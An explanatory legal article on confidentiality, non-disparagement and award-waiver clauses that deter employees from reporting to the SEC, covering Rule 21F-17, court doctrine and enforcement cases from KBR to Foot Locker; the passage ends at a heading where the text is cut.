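# Employment agreements that deter staff from reporting to regulators

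## How an employment contract can keep staff from a regulator

Employers commonly require staff to keep business information secret, and the law mostly supports this. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a clause in one, that forbids a person to reveal specified information, such as a recipe, a customer list or a product's source code. An NDA can deter reporting to regulators if it is broad enough to cover evidence of the employer's own lawbreaking and makes no exception for the officials who enforce the relevant law. Fear of a penalty may keep someone who has signed such a clause from making a lawful report, even if no court would enforce the clause. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

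The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the financial markets. Since August 2011, its Rule 21F-17 has forbidden any action to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto notes in *Restrictive Employment Agreements* that whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate nondisclosure agreements at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

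Regulators care about these agreements because they depend on insiders. An employee can tell an inspector which records are missing from those the company handed over. In *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*, the law professor Richard Moberly (2018) recalls that whistleblowers played a crucial part in exposing the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, while many of their colleagues saw clear illegality and stayed silent. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed anonymous tips and added financial rewards. If a tip to the SEC leads to penalties above $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10 to 30% of what the agency collects. By 2023 the SEC had paid over $1 billion in these awards (Fortune, 2023).

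### What staff sign, and when

A new employee signs an employment agreement with a confidentiality clause, probably without thinking about regulators. A grant of shares or a retention bonus brings another agreement and gives the employee more to lose. Vested equity, meaning company shares or similar units that an employee has already earned, can be worth more than years of salary. The law firm Debevoise, in *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), advises companies to check equity and retention agreements, handbooks, codes of conduct and training materials for wording that could discourage a report to the SEC.

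During internal investigations of suspected misconduct, KBR, an engineering and construction company, had the employees it interviewed sign a form promising not to discuss the interview or its subject without the company's permission. The form applied to the people most likely to know something worth reporting, and they could be fired for breaking the promise.

People leaving a job may be asked to sign a separation agreement, in which they usually give up legal claims in return for money or other benefits. A settlement agreement serves much the same purpose when the two sides are already in dispute. In September 2024 the SEC brought cases against seven public companies, and the offending documents came from almost every one of these stages, from new hires' contracts to settlements, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

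### The clauses

Few employers would write an outright ban on reporting crimes to the government, because it would plainly be unenforceable. *De Facto Gag Clauses* (Moberly, Thomas and Zuckerman, 2014) is about wording that has a similar effect less directly. The table covers both kinds.

| Clause | Invented sample wording | What it does to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outside disclosure | "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party." | A regulator is a third party, so the ban covers it |
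| Prior consent | "Employee shall obtain written approval from the Legal Department before discussing Company matters with any outsider." | The employee must ask the company for permission to report the company |
| Notice of agency contact | "Employee shall inform the Company within two days of any communication with a government agency." | The employee may report, but loses anonymity |
| Non-disparagement without an exception | "Employee shall make no statement to anyone that reflects badly on the Company." | A report of wrongdoing reflects badly on the company even if it is true |
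| Award waiver | "Employee gives up any payment arising from a report to a government agency." | The employee may report, but for no reward |
| Statement of no complaint | "Employee confirms that Employee has filed no complaint about the Company with any agency." | Someone who has already reported must lie, or refuse to sign and give themselves away |
| Secrecy about the agreement | "Employee shall not reveal the existence or terms of this Agreement." | The regulator does not see the other clauses |
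| Forfeiture | "On any breach, Employee forfeits all unpaid severance and all vested shares." | Every other promise in the contract now has a price |

Secrecy also makes it hard to know how common the rest are. The best count comes from Moberly, who spent eight years obtaining settlements of Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation cases from the US Labor Department and ended up with 290 usable ones. Of these, 81.7% required the employee to keep the settlement and the underlying facts confidential. Non-disparagement clauses appeared in 64.1%, though Moberly did not check how many covered statements made to the government. Another 43.8% included an award waiver, and 42.4% required the employee to disclose any other claim or any earlier contact with the government. Only 2.1% required notice of future reports. All the signers had already filed a complaint, and the settlements run only to 2013, so these figures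 are a poor guide to what an ordinary new hire signs today.

The usual remedy is a carve-out, which exempts reports to government agencies from a confidentiality or non-disparagement duty. An invented example is "Nothing in this Agreement limits Employee's right to report a possible violation of law to any government agency, with or without notice to the Company." Only 22.4% of the settlements in Moberly's sample had a carve-out for reporting misconduct.

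Some exceptions do not cover employees who report voluntarily. In 60.0% of the settlements, the employee could disclose information only as required by law, which covers answering a subpoena but not contacting a regulator unprompted. SEC examiners put that phrase on a list of suspect wordings, and WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016) reproduces the list. The placement of an exception also matters. When Fortune reported on technology companies' contracts, a spokesperson for the payments company Block pointed to its code of conduct, which allows all employees to communicate with government agencies. Legal experts said the exemption belongs in the employment contract, which seems right because a worried employee will reread the document that contains the threat.

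### When courts refuse to enforce a promise

Section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow, is the standard American statement of the public-policy doctrine. Under section 178, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement. This balancing can favor or oppose enforcement. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court applied much the same test and declined to strike down, as a class, agreements in which people give up a right to sue in return for the dismissal of criminal charges.

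Promises to hide wrongdoing from the authorities tend to fail the test. In the Federal Circuit's *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001), the Army had settled a dispute with an employee and then reported her to the German authorities for allegedly forging a document. She argued that the settlement forbade this. The court said a contract that forbade such a report would be unenforceable, because reporting possible crimes is a public policy "of the highest order".

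The California Court of Appeal's *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000) concerned a customer rather than an employee. Loralynn Halferty had put about $90,000 into ventures run by her investment adviser, Marion Hixon. To get the money back, she had to promise to tell nobody what had happened, including "any administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency". She complained to Hixon's employer anyway, and Hixon sued her for breach of contract. The court refused to enforce the clause. It was cautious about invoking public policy, repeating an old description of it as "an unruly horse", so it relied on the securities industry's written rules.

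That reliance on written rules limits the doctrine. The policy has to come from laws and precedents, and the Federal Circuit ruled out "general considerations of supposed public interests". An employee who reports fraud can cite statutes, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law has much less to cite. Someone worried about an unsafe AI system may well be in that position.

Whether an employer can enforce a confidentiality agreement also depends on who receives the information. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank holding company BofI, signed such an agreement when he joined and later took documents that he thought showed violations of securities law. In 2017 a federal court in California held that the bank could not enforce the agreement against his communications with the SEC and a banking regulator, but that "leaks to the media are not protected", as Money Laundering Watch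 reports in *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017).

A void clause has no legal effect from the start, while an unenforceable clause stays in place until a court refuses to apply it. Judges do not always distinguish the two terms (the trial court in Halferty's case used both), but the difference matters to the person who signed. If a statute voids a type of clause by name, an employee can look that up before making a report. Under the public-policy doctrine, the employee may not learn whether the clause is enforceable until the end of a lawsuit. In 2014, Moberly, Thomas and Zuckerman knew of no court that had yet ruled on de facto gag clauses under Dodd-Frank. They argued that courts would refuse to enforce such clauses, but an employee deciding whether to call the SEC that year had little more than predictions like theirs to rely on.

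### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

Many workers who sign employment agreements do not know what they have agreed to. More than two-thirds of the workers who showed their NDAs to the news site Insider in 2021 were unsure what the documents stopped them from saying, according to an extract in the Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*. These workers were volunteers, so the share may be different among all signers. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, similarly found that employees tend to think promises not to work for a competitor are binding even where they clearly are not.

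Even employees who know the law protects them may need years and large legal fees to prove it in court. Halferty signed in January 1994, Hixon sued that June, and the trial court gave judgment in April 1999, with an appeal still to come. Erhart's case took longer. He sued BofI for retaliation in 2015, and the bank brought six counterclaims, the first for breach of contract, according to the Southern District of California in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023). The jury found for him on all six and awarded him $1.5 million, according to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower sues bank employer*. In September 2023, about eight years after he sued, the court awarded him $2.4 million for his lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*.

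The loss also falls on the employee personally, while investors or the public share the benefit of the report. One employee was giving the SEC information about suspected accounting violations at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, then lost the job and signed a separation agreement that required the employee to pay $250,000 for any breach of confidentiality. Moberly recounts that the employee stopped cooperating with the SEC for fear of having to pay. The SEC had already said in 2011 that an attempt to enforce a confidentiality agreement could inhibit reports "even when such an agreement would be legally unenforceable".

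### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical employee has $2 million of vested equity, all of which she forfeits if she breaches confidentiality. She wants to go to a regulator and estimates a 10% chance of losing the equity, so her expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is $200,000. A lawyer then tells her that a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the clause. Her estimate falls to 1% and her expected loss to $20,000.

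The 10% is the chance that the company acts against her (say 25%) multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds (say 40%). The lawyer's advice lowers only the second, to 4%. Suppose a legal fight would also cost her $100,000 in fees that she never recovers. A 25% chance of a fight adds $25,000 to her expected loss, which the advice doesn't reduce.

| What she knows | Company acts | Company succeeds | Expected loss of equity | Expected fees | Total |
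|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clause alone | 25% | 40% | $200,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| The clause and a lawyer's advice | 25% | 4% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| A carve-out in the contract | 5% | 2% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| A statute that voids the clause | 2% | 0% | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A carve-out lowers both probabilities, since the company would have to sue over something its own contract permits. A notice can have about the same effect for people who have already signed. The seven companies in the SEC's 2024 cases told affected employees that their agreements did not limit contact with the agency. Such a notice has no effect on a former employee who throws it away unread.

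A statutory ban reduces the company's chance of success to zero, and a fine for using the clause should make attempts rarer. But a ban without a notice leaves much of the deterrent in place, because the ban affects her decision only if she has heard of it. If she hasn't, she still sees a forfeiture clause and a 10% risk, and her total is still $225,000.

People are probably more cautious than this arithmetic implies, especially if the $2 million is most of what they own. But the possibility of an award encourages reporting. Suppose she sees a 5% chance that her tip leads to a $10 million penalty, of which the SEC would pay her the minimum 10%. Her expected award is $50,000, slightly more than the $45,000 in the second row. An award waiver removes that incentive, so on these numbers she stays silent.

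### Obstruction before a report, retaliation after it

Much of whistleblower law deals with retaliation, in which an employer dismisses, demotes or otherwise punishes someone for reporting. The employee has a claim if the report was a protected disclosure, which depends on what it said and who received it. Such claims can be hard to win. Moberly reviewed more than 700 decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases decided by an investigator and 6.5% of those decided by an administrative law judge.

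Obstruction happens before an employee reports, so a retaliation claim does not cover it. If the clause works, the employee makes no report, the employer has nobody to punish, and the regulator never learns of the problem. An agency that waits for complaints will miss most of these cases, so it has to read the contracts. SEC examiners review firms' employment and severance agreements, codes of ethics and compliance manuals, according to WilmerHale. The SEC found that the wording of KBR's witness form was itself a violation, though it knew of no attempt to enforce the form.

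## What the SEC rule against impeding whistleblowers forbids

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section rewards and protects people who report to the SEC. It doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so the SEC's power over them depends on Rule 21F-17, which the agency wrote itself.

### The statute behind the rule

In cases that bring more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC must pay awards to people who volunteered original information that led to the case. Section 21F states that it "shall pay" them, though the SEC chooses the percentage, from 10 to 30%. The money comes from a separate fund of sanctions the SEC has collected. Some people cannot receive an award, including anyone convicted of a related crime and anyone who knowingly gives the SEC false information. The statute doesn't list people who have signed an award waiver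 among them.

Section 21F also forbids the SEC from releasing information that could identify a whistleblower, with a few exceptions, such as when it must disclose the information to a defendant in a public proceeding. A whistleblower who hires a lawyer can apply for an award anonymously but must give the SEC their name before it pays.

The statute also bans retaliation by employers. A whistleblower who suffers it can sue in federal court for reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

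Section 21F lets the SEC issue rules that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry it out, so long as they fit its purposes. The SEC used this power to adopt Rule 21F-17 in 2011. It reasoned that Congress wanted to encourage people to report, and that efforts to stop them from talking to SEC staff would defeat that aim. The SEC also cited older cases, among them *Chambers v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1995), in which a New York federal court held that agreements to conceal possible violations of federal law are against public policy. Every comment on this part of the SEC's proposal supported it. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the rule especially important because so many firms make their employees sign confidentiality agreements.

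### The wording of Rule 21F-17(a)

The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It begins "No person", whereas the statute's ban on retaliation begins "No employer". The difference mattered in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, which Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule* calls the first legal challenge to the rule. When investors accused the company's founder, Mykalai Kontilai, of misleading them, he returned their money on condition that they not go to the authorities. The defendants argued that the SEC could not protect these investors because they had never been employees.

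In July 2021 a federal judge in New York, Victor Marrero, rejected the argument that the rule covers only employees. The statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*. The rule therefore applies to agreements with customers and investors as well as staff. Keith Paul Bishop observes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule, on its face, could apply to anyone.

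The rule protects "an individual". An earlier draft said "a whistleblower", but the SEC changed the wording so that the rule would cover anyone trying to report, whether or not they had followed the official procedure for tips.

"Any action" is just as broad. The rule mentions enforcing a confidentiality agreement and threatening to enforce one, but the word "including" shows that these are only examples. The SEC also treats asking someone to sign the clause as an action, and some of its cases involve no contract. In April 2022, for example, it settled with David Hansen, a co-founder of the fraud-detection company NS8. An employee had told Hansen that the company was exaggerating its customer numbers, and the SEC found that Hansen then acted to limit the employee's access to NS8's computer systems. Hansen paid a $97,000 penalty, according to Cooley (2022).

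In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*, Hester Peirce (2022) dissented from her fellow commissioners over the meaning of "impede". She took the word in its dictionary sense, to obstruct or stand in the way, and pointed out that the employee had already sent the SEC a tip and could still talk to it. At most, she argued, Hansen had affected what the employee could tell the SEC. She also worried that companies restricting access to data for ordinary security reasons might now break the rule. The majority thought that making a report harder can be enough to impede it.

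Rule 21F-17 covers only communication "directly with the Commission staff". An agreement that stops an employee from talking to a journalist or a workplace-safety inspector doesn't break it. When the SEC settled with the security company Brink's in June 2022, Brink's promised to add a carve-out to its employment agreements for reports to any federal, state or local agency. Peirce (2022), in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, agreed that Brink's had broken the rule but said the SEC "plainly lacks statutory authority" to require so broad a carve-out. Her point seems right on the text. In 2011 the SEC said the rule would not address whether confidentiality agreements are enforceable in other situations. A company could satisfy the rule with a carve-out that names only the SEC, and its employees might still hesitate to call any other regulator.

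The word "possible" in the last phrase, "possible securities law violation", means that the employee doesn't have to be right. But the suspected violation must be of securities law. For example, the rule protects an engineer's report to the SEC that her company's product is dangerous if the company may have misled investors about the danger. The rule probably doesn't protect her report if the company said nothing to investors about the danger and had no duty to.

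### Legal privilege and contact with SEC staff

The rule has an exception for confidentiality agreements about the legal representation of a client. It covers information from privileged attorney-client communications and information obtained through work on a client's legal representation, two categories set out in another SEC rule. So a law firm can hold its lawyers to their duty of confidentiality. The exception has limits, because professional rules sometimes allow a lawyer to disclose a client's secrets, for example to prevent a serious fraud on investors.

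Calling a document confidential doesn't make it privileged, and most of what an accountant or engineer knows about the business has nothing to do with legal advice. The SEC said it left privilege intact because companies are more likely to obey the law if their managers can discuss possible violations frankly with a lawyer. It added that the rule does not stop professional or religious bodies from responding when a member breaks a recognized privilege, such as a psychiatrist's or a priest's.

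Paragraph (b) of the rule lets SEC staff talk to a company's directors, officers, members, agents and employees without the consent of the company's lawyer, provided that the person contacted the SEC first. Many SEC staff are lawyers, and legal ethics rules generally bar a lawyer from discussing a case with someone who has a lawyer in that case, unless that lawyer agrees or the law authorizes the contact. A company's lawyer may count as representing its directors and some of its employees. Without paragraph (b), an SEC lawyer who received a call from a finance director might have to ask the company's lawyer for permission to continue, which would reveal who had called.

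Business groups objected to paragraph (b) much more than to paragraph (a). They feared that the SEC would use these conversations to obtain privileged material, and some argued that the agency lacked the power to override state ethics rules. The SEC replied that the ethics rules already allow contact that the law authorizes, and that its staff would follow its existing procedures for privileged information.

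### What the SEC does not have to prove

In May 2026 the SEC found that the shoe retailer Foot Locker had broken the rule by including an award waiver in its separation agreements. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), records that the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of no employee who had stayed silent because of it. So on the SEC's reading, it does not have to prove that a waiver was enforced or that it actually deterred anyone.

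The SEC also made no finding about why Foot Locker used the waiver, and the rule doesn't mention motive. A company could still argue that "any action to impede" means an action taken *in order to* impede, which would require proof of purpose. *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al* didn't settle this because purpose wasn't in doubt. Judge Marrero (2021) found that the defendants had tried to discourage further communication by telling other investors about a lawsuit they had brought.

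Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings, and according to the order they bind nobody else. Settlements like this are good evidence of how the SEC interprets its rule, but they don't show whether a court would agree.

### What happens to the contract

Rule 21F-17 forbids conduct but does not void any clause. The SEC ordered Foot Locker to pay a penalty and commit no further violations, but it did not cancel the agreements employees had already signed. An employee who wants to be released from such a clause has to rely on another law.

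The public-policy doctrine is one possibility. In *Report and Recommendation* (2021), Gabriel Gorenstein, the magistrate judge at an earlier stage of *Collector's Coffee*, noted that a settlement "would have to give way to a valid law or regulation" forbidding one of its terms. Section 29 of the Exchange Act is another possibility.

Section 29(a) voids any provision that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules. An employee who promises not to contact the SEC is arguably excusing the company from its duty not to impede her, so Section 29(a) would void the promise. It's less clear whether Section 29(a) covers a waiver of an award. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court limited the section to waivers of the Act's substantive obligations. The SEC pays the award, and the employer owes the employee nothing under that part of the statute, so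 an employer could argue that she is free to give it up.

Congress could have prevented this argument by stating in Section 21F that no agreement may waive the whistleblower's rights and remedies. It did so for the whistleblower program that the Dodd-Frank Act also created at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

Section 29(b) voids the rights of the party who broke the law under any contract that was made in violation of the Act or its rules, or that a party could not perform without violating them. The Supreme Court explained in *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970) that the guilty party can't enforce such a contract against an unwilling innocent party, who may still be able to rely on it. At best, a departing employee would keep her severance pay and the company could not enforce the clause. A court might instead let her cancel the whole agreement, but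 then she would probably have to return the money.

Section 29(b) should be enough to void a flat ban on contact with the SEC, because the company couldn't enforce the ban without breaking the rule. It covers a waiver of whistleblower awards only if the SEC is right that the waiver impedes communication. Even without Section 29(b), the waiver may have little effect, because the SEC pays awards from its own fund under a statute that makes no exception for people who have signed a waiver. The company would probably have to sue the employee for the money afterwards, though few people reading a separation agreement will know that.

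### Whether an employee can sue

Section 21F lets whistleblowers sue over dismissal and other workplace retaliation. It gives no express right to sue over an agreement that discourages a report, so a court would have to infer one. That looks difficult after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency's rule cannot create a right to sue that Congress has not created.

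Another obstacle is that the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who "provides" information to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee who had reported only inside his company could not use Section 21F's retaliation remedy. An employee who has told nobody because a contract frightened her has an even weaker claim.

An employee who kept quiet because of her contract can still send it to the SEC. An agreement that breaks Rule 21F-17 may itself violate securities law, so the rule protects that report as well. If the company sues her for talking to the SEC, she can raise the rule as a defense. She might also ask a court to rescind the agreement under Section 29(b). The Supreme Court allowed suits of that kind under a similar provision of the Investment Advisers Act in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979). She would need a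 lawyer for all of this, and would not be compensated for the years she kept quiet.

### Award waivers and mere wording

Some critics think the SEC had no power to write the rule. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority In Adopting Rule* argues that Congress prohibited only retaliation by employers. The word "impede" does not appear in the statute, and the law firm calls the SEC's use of it "impossibly broad".

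A company could accept the rule and still deny that it covers award waivers. The rule protects "communicating", and Foot Locker's agreements expressly allowed employees to file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but had them waive any monetary award. In its order, the SEC said that the waiver raised impediments to "participation in the Commission's whistleblower program", which is not the phrase in the rule.

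The SEC's best answer is that Congress chose to use money to get people to communicate. For someone like the hypothetical employee with $2 million of vested equity, a possible award can decide whether they report. But the same reasoning could apply to generous pay, which also gives staff a reason not to report, and nobody thinks a pay rise breaks Rule 21F-17. An award waiver is different because its only function is to remove the reward that Congress attached to reporting. That's a decent argument about the statute's purpose, though a judge who starts from the word "communicating" might not accept it.

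The SEC has a stronger case against wording that forbids contact, even if the company never enforces it. Although the reasons it gave in 2011 were mostly about attempts to enforce an agreement, its main point was that an unenforceable agreement can still deter a report. That applies equally to a clause an employee has only read. Asking someone to sign is also an action in the ordinary sense. Even Peirce, who wanted to keep the rule narrow, agreed that Brink's had violated it.

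The SEC has also kept its view of award waivers under new leadership. Debevoise notes that the Foot Locker settlement was the first of its kind under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025.

### The courts and the end of *Chevron* deference

*Collector's Coffee* is the main court authority for the rule, and it produced three decisions in 2021. In May, Gorenstein only assumed that the rule was valid, because the defendants' brief was "hopelessly unclear" and didn't address the legal test. He rejected their claim that the Constitution's Contracts Clause barred the rule, because that clause applies only to the states. In July, Marrero held that the rule was within the SEC's powers. He also dismissed a First Amendment defense, because nobody has a free-speech right to enforce an illegal contract term in court. In November, he found the defendants liable.

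Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, may have been too confident in concluding that future challenges were unlikely to succeed. The facts were very unfavorable to the defendants. Their 2017 settlement barred the investors from starting any communication with the SEC but let them answer a subpoena. When the investors answered one, the company sued them anyway, according to Kramer Levin. A judge could accept everything Marrero wrote and still find that an award waiver is lawful. Other courts also don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

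The case predates *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference. Under that doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

Rule 21F-17 is probably less exposed to *Loper Bright* than many rules. Morgan Lewis' *Financial Regulation in a Post-Chevron World* (2024) notes that the SEC can still make rules, especially where a statute expressly gives it the power, as Section 21F does. Courts must still check that the SEC stayed within that power. But Marrero relied mainly on the statute's own definition of a whistleblower, and another judge could reach the same conclusion without deferring to the SEC. Other SEC rules have survived since *Loper Bright*. In October 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge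 to the agency's new stock-trading rules, according to *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright* (Sommers, Feith and Archer, 2025).

Whether the rule covers award waivers is a separate question, because it concerns the SEC's own rule and *Chevron* was about statutes. The relevant case is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the Supreme Court said courts should defer to an agency's reading of its rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. Gorenstein gave no weight to the position the SEC took in the lawsuit and applied the text directly. An employer defending an award waiver could ask a court to do the same.

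Rule 21F-17 may still be open to direct challenge, even though it dates from 2011. Suits against the federal government generally have a six-year time limit, but in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* the Supreme Court held that the six years start when a rule first injures the company that is suing (Stradley Ronon, 2024). That case concerned a rule on debit card fees, which the Federal Reserve also issued in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. A company founded in 2024 could therefore challenge Rule 21F-17 today, and one that the SEC has accused of violating it can dispute the rule's validity as part of its defense. Most accused companies would rather settle. Foot Locker's penalty was $148,000, much less than a federal lawsuit would cost.

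## How the SEC has enforced the rule, from KBR to Foot Locker

The SEC first used Rule 21F-17 against the wording of an agreement more than three and a half years after the rule took effect. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) page lists 34 actions for impeding reports between April 2015 and January 2025, 12 of them from 2024. Most are about a few sentences in a standard form, though a small number are about threats. In one of these, the SEC accused a company president, Kenneth Crumbley, of threatening to fire employees who spoke to SEC staff during an investigation.

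### KBR and the witness form

KBR's staff regularly complained to the company about possible misconduct, including possible securities violations, and its investigators interviewed employees about them. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), investigators had witnesses sign a confidentiality statement at the start of an interview. The statement came with KBR's investigation manual, though company policy did not require witnesses to sign anything. Witnesses who discussed the interview afterwards without "the prior authorization of the Law Department" risked discipline or dismissal.

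The ban had no exception for regulators, so a witness who wanted to call the SEC had to ask KBR's own lawyers first. KBR probably didn't have the SEC in mind, because it had used the form since long before the Dodd-Frank Act, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement*. The stated purpose was to protect the integrity of the review, which is a fair reason, since witnesses who compare stories can ruin an investigation.

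KBR paid $130,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, although the SEC knew of no employee whom KBR's form had stopped from reporting. On April 1, 2015, the SEC (2015) announced the case, which it called its first over restrictive wording, and said a blanket ban on discussing interviews had a "potential chilling effect".

KBR voluntarily rewrote the form. The new version says that witnesses may report possible violations of federal law to any government agency, without asking the legal department first or telling the company afterwards, which goes further than the rule requires. KBR also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the old form since August 2011. It would give them a copy of the order and a statement that they needed no permission to report to a government agency. Otherwise, someone who signed in 2012 might still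 have believed they could lose their job for calling the SEC.

### Clauses that require consent or notice

BlueLinx, a building products distributor in Atlanta, paid a $265,000 penalty in August 2016, which the SEC announced in *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). Most of its severance agreements barred former employees from sharing confidential information unless the law compelled them to. Even when the law did, some agreements required written notice to the company or written consent from its legal department. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *SEC Brings Enforcement Action For Violation of Its Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2016) quotes the SEC's finding that employees had to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and risking their severance. In 2013, when the rule was nearly two years old, BlueLinx revised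 these agreements and added a waiver of whistleblower awards. About 160 former employees signed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

A carve-out in one document may not undo a restriction in another, as the case of Guggenheim Securities, a brokerage, shows. From 2016 to 2020, its compliance manual "strictly prohibited" employees from initiating contact with any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. Employees signed an acknowledgment of the manual when they joined and every year after that. The parent company's code of conduct, which they also had to follow, let them report to the government with or without notice, but the manual required them to follow the stricter policy when policies differed. The SEC (2021) censured the firm and fined it $208,912, though again it knew of no one the manual had kept from reporting.

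The agreement used by Brink's, a cash transport company, is harder to excuse as an oversight. Weinstein, Meyer and colleagues (2022) describe the events in *SEC Penalizes Company for Confidentiality Agreements Violating Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*. On April 3, 2015, two days after the KBR order, an outside law firm sent Brink's a memo recommending that public companies review their employment agreements. About a week later, Brink's changed its confidentiality agreement, but only to add a $75,000 charge for any breach. New US employees had to sign the agreement, which barred them from disclosing business or financial information to any third party without an executive officer's written authorization.

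Brink's lawyers received repeated warnings. One emailed herself a newspaper article about another company's case in August 2016. After a law firm's bulletin that December, Brink's added a carve-out to its corporate-level severance template. The SEC (2022) noted that this protected executives from January 2017, while rank-and-file employees kept the old wording until April 2019. Brink's paid $400,000, less than the clause would have let it demand from six employees.

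An agreement can also allow employees to report to regulators but require them to notify the company. Activision Blizzard, the video game company, told departing employees that they could report to an agency, but required them to tell the company if an agency asked them for information about a complaint. The SEC charged this as a violation in February 2023. Activision's $35 million settlement also covered poor internal handling of workplace complaints, so it doesn't show how large the penalty for the clause alone would have been.

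### Award waivers and the 2024 sweep

The health insurer Health Net added a waiver of SEC whistleblower awards to its severance agreements in August 2011, after the SEC adopted the rule. About 600 employees signed between then and June 2013, according to BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Fines Company for Financial Disincentive Provision For Whistleblowers*. Health Net then deleted the reference to SEC awards but kept broader wording with the same effect until 2015. It paid $340,000, according to the SEC's announcement, *Company Punished for Severance Agreements That Removed Financial Incentives for Whistleblowing* (2016).

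BlackRock, the asset manager, paid the same amount in January 2017. Departing employees had to "waive any right to recovery of incentives for reporting of misconduct", according to the SEC's *BlackRock Charged With Removing Whistleblower Incentives in Separation Agreements* (2017). BlackRock used this wording from October 2011 to March 2016. Katten's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Recent Cautionary Tales and New Best Practices* reports that 1,067 people signed agreements containing it.

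Both companies wrote their waivers within months of the SEC creating its award program, so someone at each very likely had the program in mind. Other waivers may have a more innocent origin. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett point out that an employer may still ask a departing employee to give up money from a charge filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination and pays no whistleblower awards. That money would compensate the employee for a personal claim, which the severance payment has usually settled already. BlueLinx's waiver listed the discrimination agency first and the SEC fourth among the agencies it covered. Someone who adds the SEC to such a list may not realize that they have written an award waiver.

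That may explain why the clause was still common in September 2024, when the SEC settled with seven public companies on one day, including the credit bureau TransUnion and the hospital operator Acadia Healthcare. Their penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1,386,000 and totaled more than $3 million, according to HR Law Watch's *SEC Announces Settlements with Seven Public Companies for Violations of Exchange Act* (2024). The SEC did not find that any of the companies had tried to enforce the clause.

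### Statements that no complaint exists

From 2011 to June 2023, about 400 people leaving the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw had to affirm that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Otherwise they would not receive deferred pay and other benefits that were "sometimes worth millions of dollars", according to the SEC's order. New employees also signed a confidentiality agreement with no exception for the SEC. The SEC (2023) announced that D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in September 2023.

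In 2017 D. E. Shaw had emailed its whole staff to say that no policy or agreement stopped them from contacting regulators. The firm still paid the penalty, and the email probably never reached people who had already left. The property company CBRE made a similarly limited correction. From 2011 its separation agreements contained a no-complaint statement, and in 2015 it exempted complaints to the SEC. But the exemption applied only to new agreements, not to those already signed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Developments (September 2023)* (2023). CBRE paid $375,000.

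The SEC also charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, that month. According to the SEC (2023), 22 former employees signed an award waiver that Monolith used from February 2020 to March 2023. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* calls Monolith the first private company that the SEC charged over such agreements. Private companies also sell shares to investors, so their employees can know about securities violations. Monolith paid $225,000, more than Foot Locker would pay for almost seven times as many agreements.

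### Agreements with clients

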